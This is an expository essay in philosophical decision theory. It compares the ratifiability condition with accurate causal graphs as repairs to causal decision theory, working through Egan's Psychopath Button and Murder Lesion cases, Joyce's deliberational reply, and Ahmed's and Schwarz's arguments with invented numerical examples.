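# Ratifiability and accurate causal graphs: two repairs to causal decision theory compared

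## Causal decision theory, causal graphs and what ratifiability requires

Decision theory is the study of how people ought to choose when they do not know how things will turn out. The usual method is to calculate the expected utility of each option, by multiplying the value of every possible result by its probability and adding up the products, and then pick the option with the highest expected utility. This method does not specify which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

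Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, points out that acts are usually signs of good results only because they help to produce them. In those cases, evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not bring about.

CDT can also run into trouble when an agent's choice is evidence about what the chosen act would cause. She may calculate that an act is best, decide on it, and then learn something from her decision that makes the act look like a mistake. One proposed repair is to require that the act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best on the supposition that she has chosen it. Critics consider this condition a clumsy addition and argue that an accurate causal graph of the problem (a diagram of what influences what) makes it unnecessary.

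### The two formulas

Both theories work with options, states and utilities. A state, written K, is a hypothesis about everything the agent's act does not influence and on which the results of the act depend. David Lewis, who put CDT into this form in 1981, called it a dependency hypothesis. The utility u(A, K) is how good things are for the agent if she does A and K is true, and P stands for her degrees of belief. CDT ranks acts by

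U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where the sum runs over all the states. EDT ranks them by

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K).

The only change is from P(K) to P(K | A), the probability of K given A, which is P(K & A) divided by P(A).

The restriction on what counts as a state matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly treats passing as a state. Studying influences whether he passes, so passing is a result. The states have to be things like the difficulty of the exam and how fast he learns.

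CDT comes in other notations, some of which use conditionals ("if I were to do A, such-and-such would happen") instead of states. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow compares the founders' versions and proves that, under a few assumptions, they agree on the expected utility of every act. The main assumption is that there is a fact about what each act would lead to.

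### A barometer and its graph

A falling barometer and a storm are the stock example of correlated events where neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces the example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pressure on a stretch of coast is low on half of all days. A storm follows nine in ten of the low-pressure days and one in ten of the others. The needle is low on seven in eight low-pressure days and on one in eight of the rest. Storms then follow half of all days, but 80 percent of the days when the needle is low and 20 percent of the days when it is high. So someone who sees the needle low should expect a storm. Someone who pushes it down with a finger, paying no attention to the weather, should still be 50 percent confident of a storm.

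A causal graph shows the difference. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that changing the first would change the second. On this coast, arrows run from pressure, the common cause, to both needle and storm, and no arrow joins needle and storm.

To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside. The notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(A), and on the graph it means rubbing out every arrow that points into the variable while leaving its causes as they were. A finger on the needle removes the arrow from pressure to needle. The pressure stays where it was, and so does the chance of a storm:

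P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.5.

The same holds for any two effects of a common cause when neither influences the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, setting one effect does not change the probability of the other.

Now suppose someone can measure the pressure directly. The needle is then useless to her, because on a low-pressure day the chance of a storm is 90 percent wherever the needle stands. In a 1956 book, Hans Reichenbach called this screening off. One variable screens off a second from a third if, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the third. In symbols, P(storm | needle & pressure) = P(storm | pressure). People who work with causal graphs normally assume a general version of this, the causal Markov condition, which says that once you know a variable's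 direct causes, only learning about its effects can change its probability.

Here, a graph is accurate if its arrows match what would change under interventions. A graph with an arrow from a barometer's needle to the storm would fit the record of needles and storms, but it would wrongly imply that holding the needle up could prevent a storm.

### When the choice itself is a sign

So far, pushing the barometer needle has not been evidence about the weather, so a sensible follower of EDT would leave the needle alone too. EDT and causal decision theory can disagree only if pushing the needle is evidence about the air pressure.

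Imagine a woman on this coast with a barometer in the hall and a garden wedding tomorrow. Low pressure makes her restless without her noticing, and the restlessness makes her hurry past the barometer instead of fiddling with it. She pushes the needle up to "Fair" on only one in eight low-pressure days, and on seven in eight of the others. She knows these figures. The chance of a storm is therefore 0.2 given that she pushes the needle and 0.8 given that she leaves it alone. A storm would lower her utility by 100 units, and pushing the needle would lower it by 1 because it scratches the dial.

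On EDT, V(push) = 0.2 × (−101) + 0.8 × (−1) = −21, while V(leave) = 0.8 × (−100) = −80, so she should push. On CDT, U(push) = 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × (−1) = −51, while U(leave) = −50, so she should leave the needle alone and save the dial. The graph gives the same answer as CDT. It now has an arrow from pressure to her choice, but do(push) removes that arrow, so the chance of a storm stays at 0.5. Some theorists formulate CDT this way, with acts as interventions; Gallow lists Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour among them.

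But CDT is only as good as the description of the problem it is applied to. Suppose she draws a merged graph, which either treats her choice and its hidden cause as a single variable or has an arrow from the choice to the cause. On that graph, pushing the needle changes the air pressure, so the chance of a storm under do(push) is 0.2, and applying CDT correctly leads her to scratch the dial. Redrawing the graph fixes this mistake completely, without any new principle of rational choice.

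### What makes an act ratifiable

Informally, a ratifiable act is one that is "optimal if chosen". The phrase is from Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, who also gives the exact definition. Start with the expected utility of any option B on the supposition that the agent does A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) u(B, K).

Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every option B. To check this, the agent supposes that she does A, adjusts her beliefs about the states to fit, and uses the adjusted beliefs to compare the causal expected utilities of all her options.

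For the woman with the barometer, the figures are these:

| | Supposing she pushes (chance of a storm 0.2) | Supposing she leaves it (chance of a storm 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of pushing | −21 | −81 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | −20 | −80 |

We test an act for ratifiability by comparing the options within its column. Leaving the needle alone is better by 1 whether we suppose that she pushes or that she leaves it, so leaving it is ratifiable and pushing is not.

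EDT compares the diagonal entries in the table, −21 and −80, which rest on different probabilities of a storm. This is the whole difference between EDT and ratifiability, and it is easy to miss because V(A) and U(A | A) are the same number, as Skyrms himself notes. A test of whether an act is ratifiable uses that act's evidential value but not those of its rivals, because the rivals must be evaluated with the same storm probabilities as the act being tested.

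Unlike the formula of CDT, the definition requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding, because P(K | A) makes no sense otherwise. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that she cannot do this, since deliberating about an act rules out predicting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to her acts, as to anything else, even though CDT does not require it.

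The ratifiability condition makes no difference in the barometer case, because leaving the needle alone is better in every state and CDT already picks it. The condition can matter when the better option depends on the state. Suppose the same woman is deciding whether to take her boat out. Restlessness makes her more likely to sail, so the chance of a storm is 0.8 given that she sails and 0.2 given that she stays ashore. Sailing is worth 60 in fair weather and −40 in a storm, while staying ashore is worth 0 either way. Her present probability for a storm is 0.5, so CDT gives sailing an expected utility of 10, and she should go. But if she supposes that she does go, the chance of a storm rises to 0.8 and the expected utility of sailing falls to −20. Sailing is therefore not ratifiable, because staying ashore now looks better.

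Staying is not ratifiable either. Supposing that she stays, the chance of a storm is 0.2 and sailing would have been worth 40. With only two options, if the act that is now ahead is unratifiable, the other must be too. Her present figure for sailing, 10, is the average of −20 and 40, weighted by the probabilities of her sailing and staying (a half each). So an act that is ahead now but behind on the supposition that she does it must be ahead on the supposition that she does the other.

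### Supposing the decision or supposing the act

Definitions of ratifiability differ over what the agent supposes. Jeffrey had her suppose that she has made a final decision to perform the act, while Paul Weirich in 1985 and William Harper in 1986 had her suppose that she performs it. The difference doesn't matter if deciding on an act guarantees performing it.

The expected utility of an act can differ from the expected utility of deciding to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver at a flooded stretch of highway. Driving through may have a high expected utility because it is the quickest way home, but deciding to drive through may have a low one because the water may swamp the car before it gets across.

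A gap between deciding and acting can also change what the agent learns. Suppose that the woman with the boat often loses her nerve at the quay unless she is restless. Then her decision to sail is weak evidence of a storm and might put the chance at 0.55, while actually sailing still puts it at 0.8. If a causal theorist supposes that she has decided to sail, the expected utility of sailing is 0.45 × 60 − 0.55 × 40 = 5, which beats staying ashore. Supposing that she actually sails gives −20, which does not. Joyce narrows the gap by having the agent suppose that she has chosen the act irrevocably.

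### From a condition to a rule

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, to repair his evidential theory after he concluded from Newcomb's problem that the theory sometimes gave the wrong answer. Causal theorists adopted the idea in the same decade and combined it with their own formula.

Under the resulting ratifiability rule, an agent discards every act that is not ratifiable, then chooses the remaining act with the highest causal expected utility, U(A). Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* describes this rule and a variant that ranks the remaining acts by U(A | A) instead.

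The variant can select a different act, as one of Skyrms's examples shows. A friendly demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform and has arranged a reward of 1 if it predicted the first act or 2 if it predicted the second. She gets nothing if she performs the other act. She is certain that the prediction is correct and 90 percent sure that it was the first act. Both acts are ratifiable, because if she supposes that she will perform either one, she is certain that the reward is for that act. Given her present beliefs, the first act has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.2, so the ratifiability rule selects the first. The variant compares the full rewards, 1 and 2, and selects the second.

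And if no act survives the first step, as with the boat, the rule gives no advice at all.

The boat case also makes it hard to tell by inspection whether CDT needs the ratifiability condition or only a better description of the problem. A better graph removed the error of merging her choice with the air pressure, but the boat case contains no such error. Its graph includes pressure as a common cause, and the 10 for sailing follows correctly from what she now believes, yet she cannot settle on sailing without finding a reason to stay ashore. A defender of ratifiability will say that the condition is meant for such cases. A critic can answer that the description is still incomplete, either because it leaves out the restlessness or because it stops before she has used all the free evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce thinks she must use that evidence before she acts on any expected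 utility.

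## The Psychopath Button: one problem, two proposed repairs

The best-known case with the same structure as the boat comes from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007). Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

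Egan, who credits the case to David Braddon-Mitchell, thinks Paul would be irrational to press the button but that CDT recommends pressing it. He bases his verdict on the general principle that, faced with two options, you shouldn't choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He makes an exception for gambles in which a small chance of something very good is worth the risk. Egan had been a convert to CDT, and he says he has no other theory to replace it with.

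### What the button is worth

The following numbers are invented. Not pressing is worth 0 to Paul. Pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. He now thinks there is a 0.05 chance that he is a psychopath. The chance is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he refrains.

Plain CDT uses the 0.05:

U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Refraining is worth 0, so Paul should press. The ratifiability test uses the other two probabilities:

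| | Supposing he presses (chance of psychopathy 0.9) | Supposing he refrains (chance of psychopathy 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of pressing | −89 | 8.9 |
| Expected utility of refraining | 0 | 0 |

Paul should prefer to refrain if he supposes that he presses, and to press if he supposes that he refrains. Neither act is ratifiable, so the ratifiability rule excludes both and gives no verdict.

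The lack of a verdict is more of a problem here than it was in the boat case. Few people have a firm opinion about whether the woman should sail, but Egan reports that almost everyone thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press the button. A repair to CDT ought to explain why they are right or wrong.

Egan considers a version of the ratifiability rule that does give an answer. He calls it lexical ratificationism, according to *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post about his paper. Under this rule, an agent follows EDT if none of her options is ratifiable. Paul would then refrain, because EDT assigns −89 to pressing and 0 to refraining. The ratifiability condition only determines that EDT applies here. Egan rejects the view because in some cases with three options, the only ratifiable one looks like the worst.

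### A recipe for counterexamples

*Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a post by Stuart Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, describes Egan's general method for constructing cases like Paul's. You start with a case that makes trouble for EDT, in which a common cause produces both an act and a bad result. Then you change the case so that the common cause still produces the act, but makes the act produce the bad result instead of producing it directly.

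The barometer case has the first structure, since a storm would ruin the wedding whatever the woman did to the needle. The boat case has the second, since a storm harms her only if she sails. Armstrong's example is a gene that makes people want to smoke and causes cancer only in those who smoke. Psychopathy plays the same role for Paul, since it disposes people to press the button and makes pressing it fatal.

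The recipe also requires the agent to think the common cause is probably absent. Armstrong points out that if the gene were common, CDT would advise against smoking too. If Paul's probability of being a psychopath is q, pressing is worth 10 − 110q. CDT favours pressing only when this is positive, which requires q to be below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Egan thinks that CDT gets the original cases right and the altered ones wrong for the same reason: it relies on the agent's present beliefs about the states. He illustrates the problem with a time traveller who wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria. She could smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. If she is well equipped and hasn't decided which to attempt, she may be confident that she would prevent the fire if she tried. But she knows that the fire happened, so she also knows that any attempt she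 does make to prevent it will fail. Egan gives a similar example in which an infallible oracle tells someone to expect a bite from a rabid dog. He advises that person to prepare for the bite by getting vaccinated and wearing thick clothes, and to leave the neighbours' dogs alone.

### An arrow from the button to psychopathy

Underneath Armstrong's post, a commenter dismisses Egan's examples as "generally worthless or wrong" and proposes a different repair. Paul believes that only a psychopath would push the button. The commenter thinks Paul can encode this belief in his causal graph as "if I push the button, I will be a psychopath", and that not pushing is then the right choice under CDT. The commenter holds that odd problems simply have odd graphs, and prefers this repair to "his 'ratifiability' idea", apparently meaning Egan's discussion of ratifiability, because it avoids "bolting a clunky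 condition onto the sleek apparatus of CDT".

With an arrow from pressing to psychopathy, the chance that Paul is a psychopath under do(press) is 0.9, so pressing is worth −89 and CDT favours refraining. Refraining is also ratifiable on this graph. Supposing that Paul refrains no longer makes pressing look safe, because pressing would still turn him into a psychopath. If the graph is accurate, CDT doesn't need a ratifiability condition in this case.

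The reasoning, given in another comment in the thread, is that the decision-maker is responsible for drawing the diagram, and that a bad answer from a bad diagram isn't a weakness in CDT. This seems right, as it was for the merged barometer graph, but it means someone also has to check the new arrow.

We can check this by imagining that a stranger forces Paul's hand down on the button. In the case as Egan tells it, this surely wouldn't make Paul a psychopath, so if he wasn't one already, he survives. The accurate graph has an arrow from psychopathy to pressing, and do(press) removes it. The chance that Paul is a psychopath therefore stays at 0.05, and pressing is worth 4.5 again. So an accurate graph still gives the answer that Egan objects to.

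The added arrow would be accurate in some versions of the story. For example, the machine might be unable to diagnose anyone and simply classify whoever presses the button as a psychopath. That is a different and much easier problem, in which Paul would die even if a stranger forced him to press the button, and CDT would rightly recommend against pressing it.

The commenter's sentence, "If I push the button, I will be a psychopath", is plausible because it is true as a claim about evidence, like "if the needle is low, there will be a storm". Turning it into a causal arrow mistakenly makes the probability of being a psychopath under do(press) equal to the probability given pressing. The woman with the barometer made the same mistake when she scratched her dial.

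The commenter doesn't apply the trick consistently either. In another of Egan's cases, a brain lesion makes people attempt murder, and the commenter insists in the same comment that choosing to shoot "won't add or remove the lesion". This is the forced-hand test, and it gives the right answer. The commenter gives no reason for treating psychopathy differently.

### Can Paul be confident that only psychopaths press?

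The commenter anticipates part of this objection, arguing that if psychopathy causes people to push the button and pushing does not cause psychopathy, then Paul should not be confident that only psychopaths would push it.

This is mistaken as a general claim about evidence. Suppose 10,000 people are in Paul's position and 500 of them are psychopaths. Under the invented probabilities, about 405 of the psychopaths and 45 of the others press the button. Nine in ten of those who press are therefore psychopaths, even though pressing didn't make anyone a psychopath. An effect can be strong evidence of its cause, just as a low reading on a pressure gauge is strong evidence of low pressure.

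The reply is partly right, though. To be justified in his confidence, Paul needs to know both that psychopathy makes people press and that other people hardly ever do. If half of the 9,500 non-psychopaths pressed, psychopaths would make up only about 8 percent of those who press, and pressing would be worth about 1.4 even supposing that Paul presses. Pressing would then be ratifiable, and CDT would recommend it. So the commenter could fairly ask how Paul knows what everyone else does. But Egan has stipulated that Paul is confident, and the direction of the arrow doesn't make that confidence unreasonable.

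### What else changes?

Later in the thread, the argument is about what "cause" means. One comment, discussing a different problem, suggests finding an event's effects by asking "if we change X, what also changes?" and counts changes before the event as well as after it. The added arrow is defensible by this standard, because Paul would probably have had to be different beforehand to press the button of his own accord, and that difference might well be psychopathy.

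One opponent accepts that CDT gives different answers if "cause" has this meaning, but doubts that its creators meant this. Others complain that the result is a new theory under an old name. They have a point, since Egan, following Lewis, specifies that the conditionals in CDT are non-backtracking, meaning that we suppose the agent acts differently but hold the past fixed. A more important problem is that if Paul's choice can count as a cause of his psychopathy, the woman's choice can also count as a cause of the air pressure, and CDT loses the advantage over EDT that her case was supposed to show.

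A more promising suggestion in the thread comes from someone who knows how epidemiologists handle the problem. To find out what smoking does to smokers, they don't want its average effect on everybody, because the people who choose to smoke may be unusually vulnerable. They estimate the "effect of treatment on the treated", which is

E[C(s) | s] − E[C(s′) | s].

C(s) is the cancer rate if we intervene to make people smoke, and C(s′) is the rate if we intervene to stop them. The "| s" restricts both terms to people who would naturally smoke.

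We can do the same calculation for the 10,000 people with the button. About 450 would naturally press it. For them, pressing has an expected utility of −89, and they would get 0 if a stranger held them back. The other 9,550 would naturally refrain, and they would get 8.9 on average if a stranger forced them to press. These are the numbers in the ratifiability table. In general, U(B | A) is the expected utility of do(B) among people who would naturally do A.

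This makes the two repairs look much less like rivals. We can represent the ratifiability test on an accurate graph just by splitting one variable into two, one for what Paul is disposed to choose and one for what happens to the button. His disposition is evidence about psychopathy, but the intervention affects only the button, so no arrow has to run from pressing to psychopathy. Epidemiologists routinely calculate the quantity that the ratifiability test uses, so it is hard to call the condition clunky.

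According to the comment, CDT fails in these cases by "leaving info on the table", and the repair is to use that information. But Paul doesn't yet have all of it. The figure of −89 applies if he is one of the natural pressers and 8.9 applies if he isn't, and he is still making up his mind.

### Staying undecided

CDT's figure of 4.5 assumes that Paul gives himself about a 4.5 percent chance of pressing the button. (It is a coincidence that the two figures match.) His present probability of being a psychopath, 0.05, has to be an average of 0.9 (if he presses) and 0.01 (if he refrains), weighted by how likely he thinks he is to do each. CDT therefore recommends pressing when Paul is more than 95 percent sure that he won't.

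In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz thinks that this undermines Egan's objection. If pressing is rational and Paul knows that he is rational, he should expect to press, so he can't remain confident that he is not a psychopath. He can have the beliefs that Egan gives him only if he expects to act irrationally, and it isn't obvious what a theory of ideal rationality should imply about someone like that. Even if Paul started with these beliefs, he would lose them when he decided to press, and CDT would then favour refraining.

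In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) argues that Egan misapplies CDT by making agents commit too soon. This answer follows from Joyce's view about free evidence.

If p is Paul's probability that he will press, then pressing is worth 8.9 − 97.9p to him, so it looks worse the more he expects to do it. The value is zero when p is 1/11, and his probability of being a psychopath is then also 1/11. Schwarz thinks a rational agent should end up in this kind of state, undecided between two acts that look equally good. In his own version of the case, the loss is 90 instead of 100, and pressing is a sure sign of psychopathy. The agent in that version should be 90 percent inclined to do nothing and 10 percent inclined to press.

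It is odd to recommend a state of indecision to someone who asked what to do. Ahmed asks how an agent could be fairly confident of doing one thing while being indifferent between it and the alternative, unless he has stopped acting as an agent. Schwarz compares the agent to someone who picks one of two equally good options and can then be confident of taking it without thinking it any better than the other. Schwarz also suggests that in unstable cases like Paul's, some process below conscious reasoning selects the act. On this view, the agent controls how inclined he is towards each option but has only probabilistic control over what his body eventually does.

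This explains why CDT doesn't simply recommend pressing, but it doesn't fully support the common intuition that pressing would be irrational. An undecided Paul presses about one time in eleven. If pressing is still a 90 percent reliable sign of psychopathy when it results from indecision, someone who cares about Paul should expect him to lose about 8 units by being undecided, because one-eleventh of −89 is roughly −8. He would lose nothing if he were certain to refrain. CDT doesn't count this loss against indecision, because both acts are worth 0 from Paul's point of view. Egan would presumably say that this repeats CDT's original mistake.

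How much Paul can learn before he acts depends on how well he knows himself. As *Problems for Decision Theories* points out, a man with perfect access to his own beliefs and desires would already know whatever was going to make him press, so he would learn nothing more from his decision. Adding an agent's urges to the graph rests on the same idea. But the blog post holds that a fully general decision theory should cover people who lack such insight. Paul also can't escape the problem by noticing that he is inclined to refrain, concluding that he is safe and then pressing, because the evidence in Egan's problem is his final choice, not a passing inclination.

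### If Paul chooses an intention

CDT's defenders can also reach the popular answer by treating Paul's options as intentions rather than acts. An intention settles what someone will do unless he reconsiders, and whether he reconsiders is mostly a matter of habit. One sensible habit is to reconsider if far more turns out to be at stake than he thought when he formed the intention, and not to reconsider if far less is. For example, someone who resolves while sober never to drive home drunk is thinking of the risk to his life, so he shouldn't reconsider when he is drunk and thinking only of the taxi fare.

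Suppose that Paul forms the intention to press the button to gain 10. He is now 90 percent sure that he is a psychopath. Because his life is at stake, he reconsiders, finds that pressing is worth −89, and decides to refrain. He is now 99 percent sure that he is not a psychopath, so pressing looks attractive again. But he decided to refrain in order to save his life, and if he has sensible habits, he won't reopen the question just to gain 10.

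He can also foresee all of this. If he would end up refraining even after intending to press, and would lose 1 unit through wasted effort, then intending to press is worth −1. Intending to refrain is worth 0, so CDT recommends intending to refrain from the start.

One could reasonably object that Paul shouldn't reconsider because of a change of mind he foresaw. When he formed the intention to press, he knew he would soon think himself a psychopath, so he has already taken this into account. The usual answer is that foreseeing a change of mind matters less than how much is at stake. A boy who vows never to date girls, knowing that he will want to when he is older, should still reconsider once he wants to.

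This defence gives the answer most people want, but it relies on a rule about when Paul should stop calculating. Refraining is still not ratifiable, because if he recalculated after settling on it, he would find pressing better by 8.9. The rule is an addition to CDT's formula, just as the ratifiability condition is, so anyone who objects to that condition as ad hoc should also object to this rule.

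### Ahmed's case for pressing

Ahmed himself responds to Egan by defending pressing. He compares the button with Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box, which always contains a thousand dollars. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the second box adds a thousand either way. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if cases like this don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either, so Egan has added nothing to the case against it.

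He supports the comparison with an argument about three options. Button A is Egan's button. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it doesn't suggest that you are one, and it costs a small fee, here 1 unit.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −100 | 10 |
| Press B | −101 | 9 |
| Press nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Paul can only press B or do nothing, his chance of being a psychopath stays at 0.05 and pressing B is worth 3.5, so everyone should agree that he ought to press it. If he has to press either A or B, then A is better by 1 whether he is a psychopath or not. This choice has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so anyone who takes both boxes there should press A here. If A is better than B, and B is better than nothing, then A must be better than nothing, and Paul should press A, which is Egan's button. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed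 concludes that anyone who trusts the intuition against pressing must give up the transitivity of preference in some other case. He considers this untenable and says that CDT stands.

Schwarz replies that A's value differs between the choices. If Paul has to press A or B, a causal theorist should expect him to press A, so Paul should think he is probably a psychopath. On the invented figures, A is then worth −89 and B is worth −90, and doing nothing would be better than either if it were allowed. The judgement that B beats doing nothing relied on a 0.05 chance of psychopathy, which Paul no longer believes. The two comparisons therefore use different beliefs, and we can't combine them into a single ranking. Schwarz also finds the choice between A and B strange, because the psychopaths will die either way and it is unclear why only a psychopath would decline to pay a pointless fee. For the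 example to work, being a psychopath must correlate strongly with following CDT.

Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, tries to make the argument work by offering Paul all three options at once. He argues that doing nothing is inferior to B and B is inferior to A, so if any option is rational, it must be A. Taking B away again can't make A irrational, since B was an inferior option. In a footnote to a parallel case, Noonan admits that an agent convinced he will take the counterpart of A must think that the counterpart of doing nothing would be better than that of B. He maintains that the agent still has his original argument for B, but it is difficult to see how, if the agent is a causal theorist. That argument depends on Paul assigning a low probability to being a psychopath, and he assigns it a high probability if he expects to press A.

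Noonan accepts Ahmed's link between the two problems but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Egan that pressing is irrational, and infers that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is irrational too. But his reason for rejecting the button points to a difference between the cases. Someone who takes both boxes knows she will get a thousand dollars more than if she had taken only one, whatever the predictor did. Paul has no such guarantee, because pressing leaves him better off only if he is not a psychopath. If Schwarz is right that the argument from the three buttons fails, a causal theorist can take both boxes without being committed to pressing the button.

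## Murder Lesion: Joyce's reply that deliberation must finish first

Schwarz thinks a rational agent in Paul's position would end up undecided. Joyce reaches a similar conclusion about Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases, and describes how an agent would reason to it. He replies to Egan that CDT does not require her to act on the beliefs she starts with, because she still has evidence to take into account.

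### The case in numbers

In Joyce's version, Mary (Egan's name for the assassin) has a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred. She has no moral qualms and only cares whether life in her country gets better. If she shoots and hits, the crown prince takes over and life improves (worth 10). If she shoots and misses, an angry Alfred makes life much worse (worth −30). If she doesn't shoot, nothing changes (worth 0).

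Mary is a random member of a population in which 20 percent of people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit. In a group of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Shoot | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 | 40 | 200 |
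| No lesion | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Mary therefore starts out 24 percent confident that she will shoot. Her chance of having the lesion is two thirds (160/240) given that she shoots, and about 5.3 percent (40/760) given that she refrains. Joyce gives the second figure as 5.5 percent and assigns the probability 0.04 to the wrong combination of act and lesion, but neither slip affects his argument.

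CDT uses the overall figure of 20 percent:

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Refraining is worth 0, so CDT seems to recommend shooting. But neither act is ratifiable, because whichever one Mary supposes she will perform, the other looks better. Shooting is worth about −16.7 if she supposes she will shoot and about 7.9 if she supposes she will refrain.

Egan thinks CDT requires Mary to shoot, but that only refraining is rational. Joyce rejects both claims. He agrees that she shouldn't shoot straight away, but thinks refraining straight away would be just as premature.

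### Evaluating an act and acting on it

Joyce thinks that Egan conflates two principles. Joyce accepts Current Evaluation, the principle that an agent should at any moment evaluate her options by their causal expected utilities, calculated from her beliefs at that moment. Mary should therefore assign shooting a value of 2 when she begins deliberating. He rejects a second principle, which he attributes to Egan, that she must also perform whichever act currently has the highest causal expected utility.

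Joyce replaces the rejected principle with Full Information. An agent should act on her current evaluations only if her beliefs incorporate all the evidence that is freely available to her and relevant to what her acts would cause.

He illustrates this with a blackjack player who has seen one of her own cards, a seven, and the dealer's eight. Her second card is face down, and she can look at it without penalty. She knows that she should stand if her cards total at least 17 and ask for another card otherwise. Without looking, she calculates that she has a 40 percent chance of holding 17 or more, so asking for another card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation is correct, but it would be silly to act on it before looking at the card.

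Mary started with the population statistics, which gave her a 24 percent chance of shooting. Having done the calculation, she now thinks shooting is her best option, but she hasn't yet updated her beliefs on the evidence this preference provides.

### How reflection changes her beliefs

This fact matters because of two assumptions. The first, about freedom, is that Mary believes she will do whatever she finally judges best. Discovering that shooting looks best should therefore make her more confident that she will shoot. It would be strange for her to think that shooting is the better option and that she is free to do it, yet still be 76 percent sure that she won't.

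The second is that her preference is evidence about the lesion. Joyce argues that this must be true in any version of the case that threatens CDT. If Mary becomes more confident that she will shoot, and shooting is a sign of the lesion, she should also become more confident that she has it. That lowers the value of shooting, which is 10 − 40 × P(lesion).

Joyce borrows a model of this process from Skyrms. In each round, the agent calculates the expected utility of every act and compares it with the "status quo", which is the average of those utilities weighted by how likely she is to perform each act. She then becomes more confident that she will perform the acts above the average and less confident that she will perform those below it. Mary's average starts at 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. Shooting is above it and refraining is below it, so she becomes slightly more confident that she will shoot.

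One of the rules Joyce considers makes the size of the change exact. We add 30 to every utility so that the worst possible result is worth 0, then multiply the probability of each act by its expected utility and divide by the average. Mary's new probability of shooting is

0.24 × 32 / 30.48 = 0.252.

If the chance of the lesion given each act stays fixed at two thirds and 1/19, her overall chance of having it rises to 20.7 percent and the value of shooting falls to 1.71. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

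| Round | Chance that she shoots | Chance of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.0% | 20.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 25.2% | 20.7% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 21.4% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 28.7% | 22.9% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 30.8% | 24.2% | 0.34 |
| Limit | 32.1% | 25.0% | 0 |

The process stops when Mary puts the chance that she has the lesion at 25 percent, because shooting is then worth as much as refraining (10 − 40 × 0.25 = 0). If she had started with a higher estimate, refraining would have looked better, and the same process would have lowered her estimate to 25 percent.

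The details of the rule don't affect the result of Mary's deliberation. Suppose she had used all her evidence and still preferred to shoot. She would then learn nothing new about the lesion from noticing this preference. But by the second assumption she always learns something from noticing it unless the two acts are tied, so she can't have used all her evidence. The same argument applies if she prefers to refrain. Joyce concludes that Mary should be indifferent, and that she may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin of any bias.

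### How likely is she to shoot?

Joyce's argument fixes Mary's final probability of having the lesion but not her final probability of shooting. The 32.1 percent in the table follows only because the calculation kept the chance of the lesion given each act fixed. If p is the chance that she shoots, then

(2/3)p + (1/19)(1 − p) = 1/4,

which gives p = 9/28, or about 32.1 percent. Joyce's rule approaches the same number, so the two calculations agree.

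Mary could instead keep the chance of each act given the lesion fixed. She would then continue to believe that people with the lesion shoot 80 percent of the time and everyone else 10 percent of the time. With a 25 percent chance of the lesion, her chance of shooting would be

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

In his 2009 talk, Joyce called the method that gives 9/28 "free" updating, because Mary treats a change in how likely she is to shoot as something she has learned about herself, regardless of the statistics for people with and without the lesion. He called the other method "constrained" updating. A constrained agent assumes that the statistics apply to her as they do to anyone else, so she thinks that if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is still only 10 percent, however strongly she feels inclined to shoot. Joyce leaned towards constrained updating but admitted that he had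 no principled argument against free updating.

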